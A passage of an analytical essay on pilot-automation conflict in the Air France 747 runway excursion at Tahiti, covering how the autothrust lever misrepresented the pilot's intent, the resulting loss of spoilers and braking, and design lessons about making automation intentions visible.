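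A clearer message, such as "Going around: automatic approach still active," would have given the crew the target and the reason, and prompted them to disconnect the system. If a question had followed two seconds after the copilot began to hold the levers, the crew would still have had about 19 seconds before touchdown. That might have been long enough to disconnect the thrust, but it would have been a poor time to start explaining an unfamiliar mode.

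The crew may not have needed to understand the conflict fully to resolve it. The BEA heard indirectly that several Air France pilots had met the same behaviour before and had switched off the automation without finding out why it happened. A plain indication that the pilot and the automation disagreed could have prompted this crew to do the same. But resolving a conflict without understanding it has a drawback. The earlier pilots did not report the behaviour, so the next crew learned nothing from them.

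### A lever that misreported the pilot's intention

The worst consequences came after the lever slipped. With engine 1 producing forward thrust at touchdown, the aircraft did not raise its spoilers, the wing panels that help put its weight on the wheels, and its automatic brakes switched off. The designers had taken a thrust lever forward of idle to mean that the pilot intended to go around, which would make braking dangerous.

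In this case, the automatic thrust had moved the lever against the pilot's wishes, and other automatic systems then used the lever's position as evidence of what the pilot wanted. This is a risk when one lever conveys both the pilot's intentions to the automation and the automation's to the pilot, because a position sensor can't show which of them moved it. A force sensor, or a record of which motor was driving the lever, could have helped to distinguish the pilot's command from the automation's.

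The automatic thrust disconnected two seconds after touchdown, as designed. But the lever stayed forward and engine 1 remained at very high power, much as the stabilizer at Nagoya had stayed at its limit after the autopilots disconnected. Neither pilot noticed the lever, and they applied reverse thrust on the other engines. The aircraft pulled to the right, left the runway near its end and stopped with its nose in the lagoon. Everyone survived, and four passengers were slightly injured.

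The landing would probably have ended safely without the slip. The aircraft touched down about 900 metres along a 3,415-metre runway. The manufacturer calculated for the BEA that it could have stopped in 1,040 metres with working spoilers, maximum manual braking and reverse thrust on only two engines.

### What a visible intention leaves unsolved

Even if the crew had known exactly what the automation was doing, they would still have had to decide which side was right. At 21:04:10 the aircraft was at a suitable speed, the crew could see the runway, and landing was a reasonable plan. The unwanted thrust from the conflict then made the aircraft much too fast, so the automation's target became safer than landing. Under the airline's rules, the crew should have gone around by the time the captain warned about the speed.

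FAA's *Boeing 747-428B* describes continuing an unstable approach as contrary to industry standards, and says that once a go-around has begun, the crew should complete it. The advice about completing a go-around is good for a crew who know that one has started, but these pilots did not know. The captain decided to continue the approach because the weather was good and the runway was long and dry. A display of the automation's intention would have given him another reason to reconsider, though he could still have chosen to land.

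Billings's principles require the human to remain in command, but they don't guarantee that the human will decide well. When an operator understands the automation's goal and still opposes it, as happened in Toulouse, settling the conflict requires a rule about which side has authority.

The requirement also assumes a single operator, but airliners have two pilots. At Bangalore, one pilot set the target on the panel and the other made the control inputs. At Tahiti, the captain wanted less speed, while the copilot was fighting the system that had caused the excess. A system that prompted the crew for their intention would need a rule for which pilot's answer counted, and each pilot would need to hear the other's answer.

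Designers also need a better measure of success than whether the operator feels understood, since drivers at Delft could feel understood by a car that was following a fixed path. Designers could instead ask operators to state the automation's current target and predict its next action. They could also compare the operator's actual target with the one the automation had recorded.

Preventing a conflict is sometimes better than making an intention visible. After the Tahiti accident, according to the FAA, Boeing changed the automation's logic for this type of approach so that it behaved more as it did on precision approaches, and offered the update to airlines. The BEA had also recommended a temporary ban on using automatic thrust below the decision height on such approaches. These measures were meant to prevent an unexpected go-around, which a better display would only have helped pilots to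 recognise.
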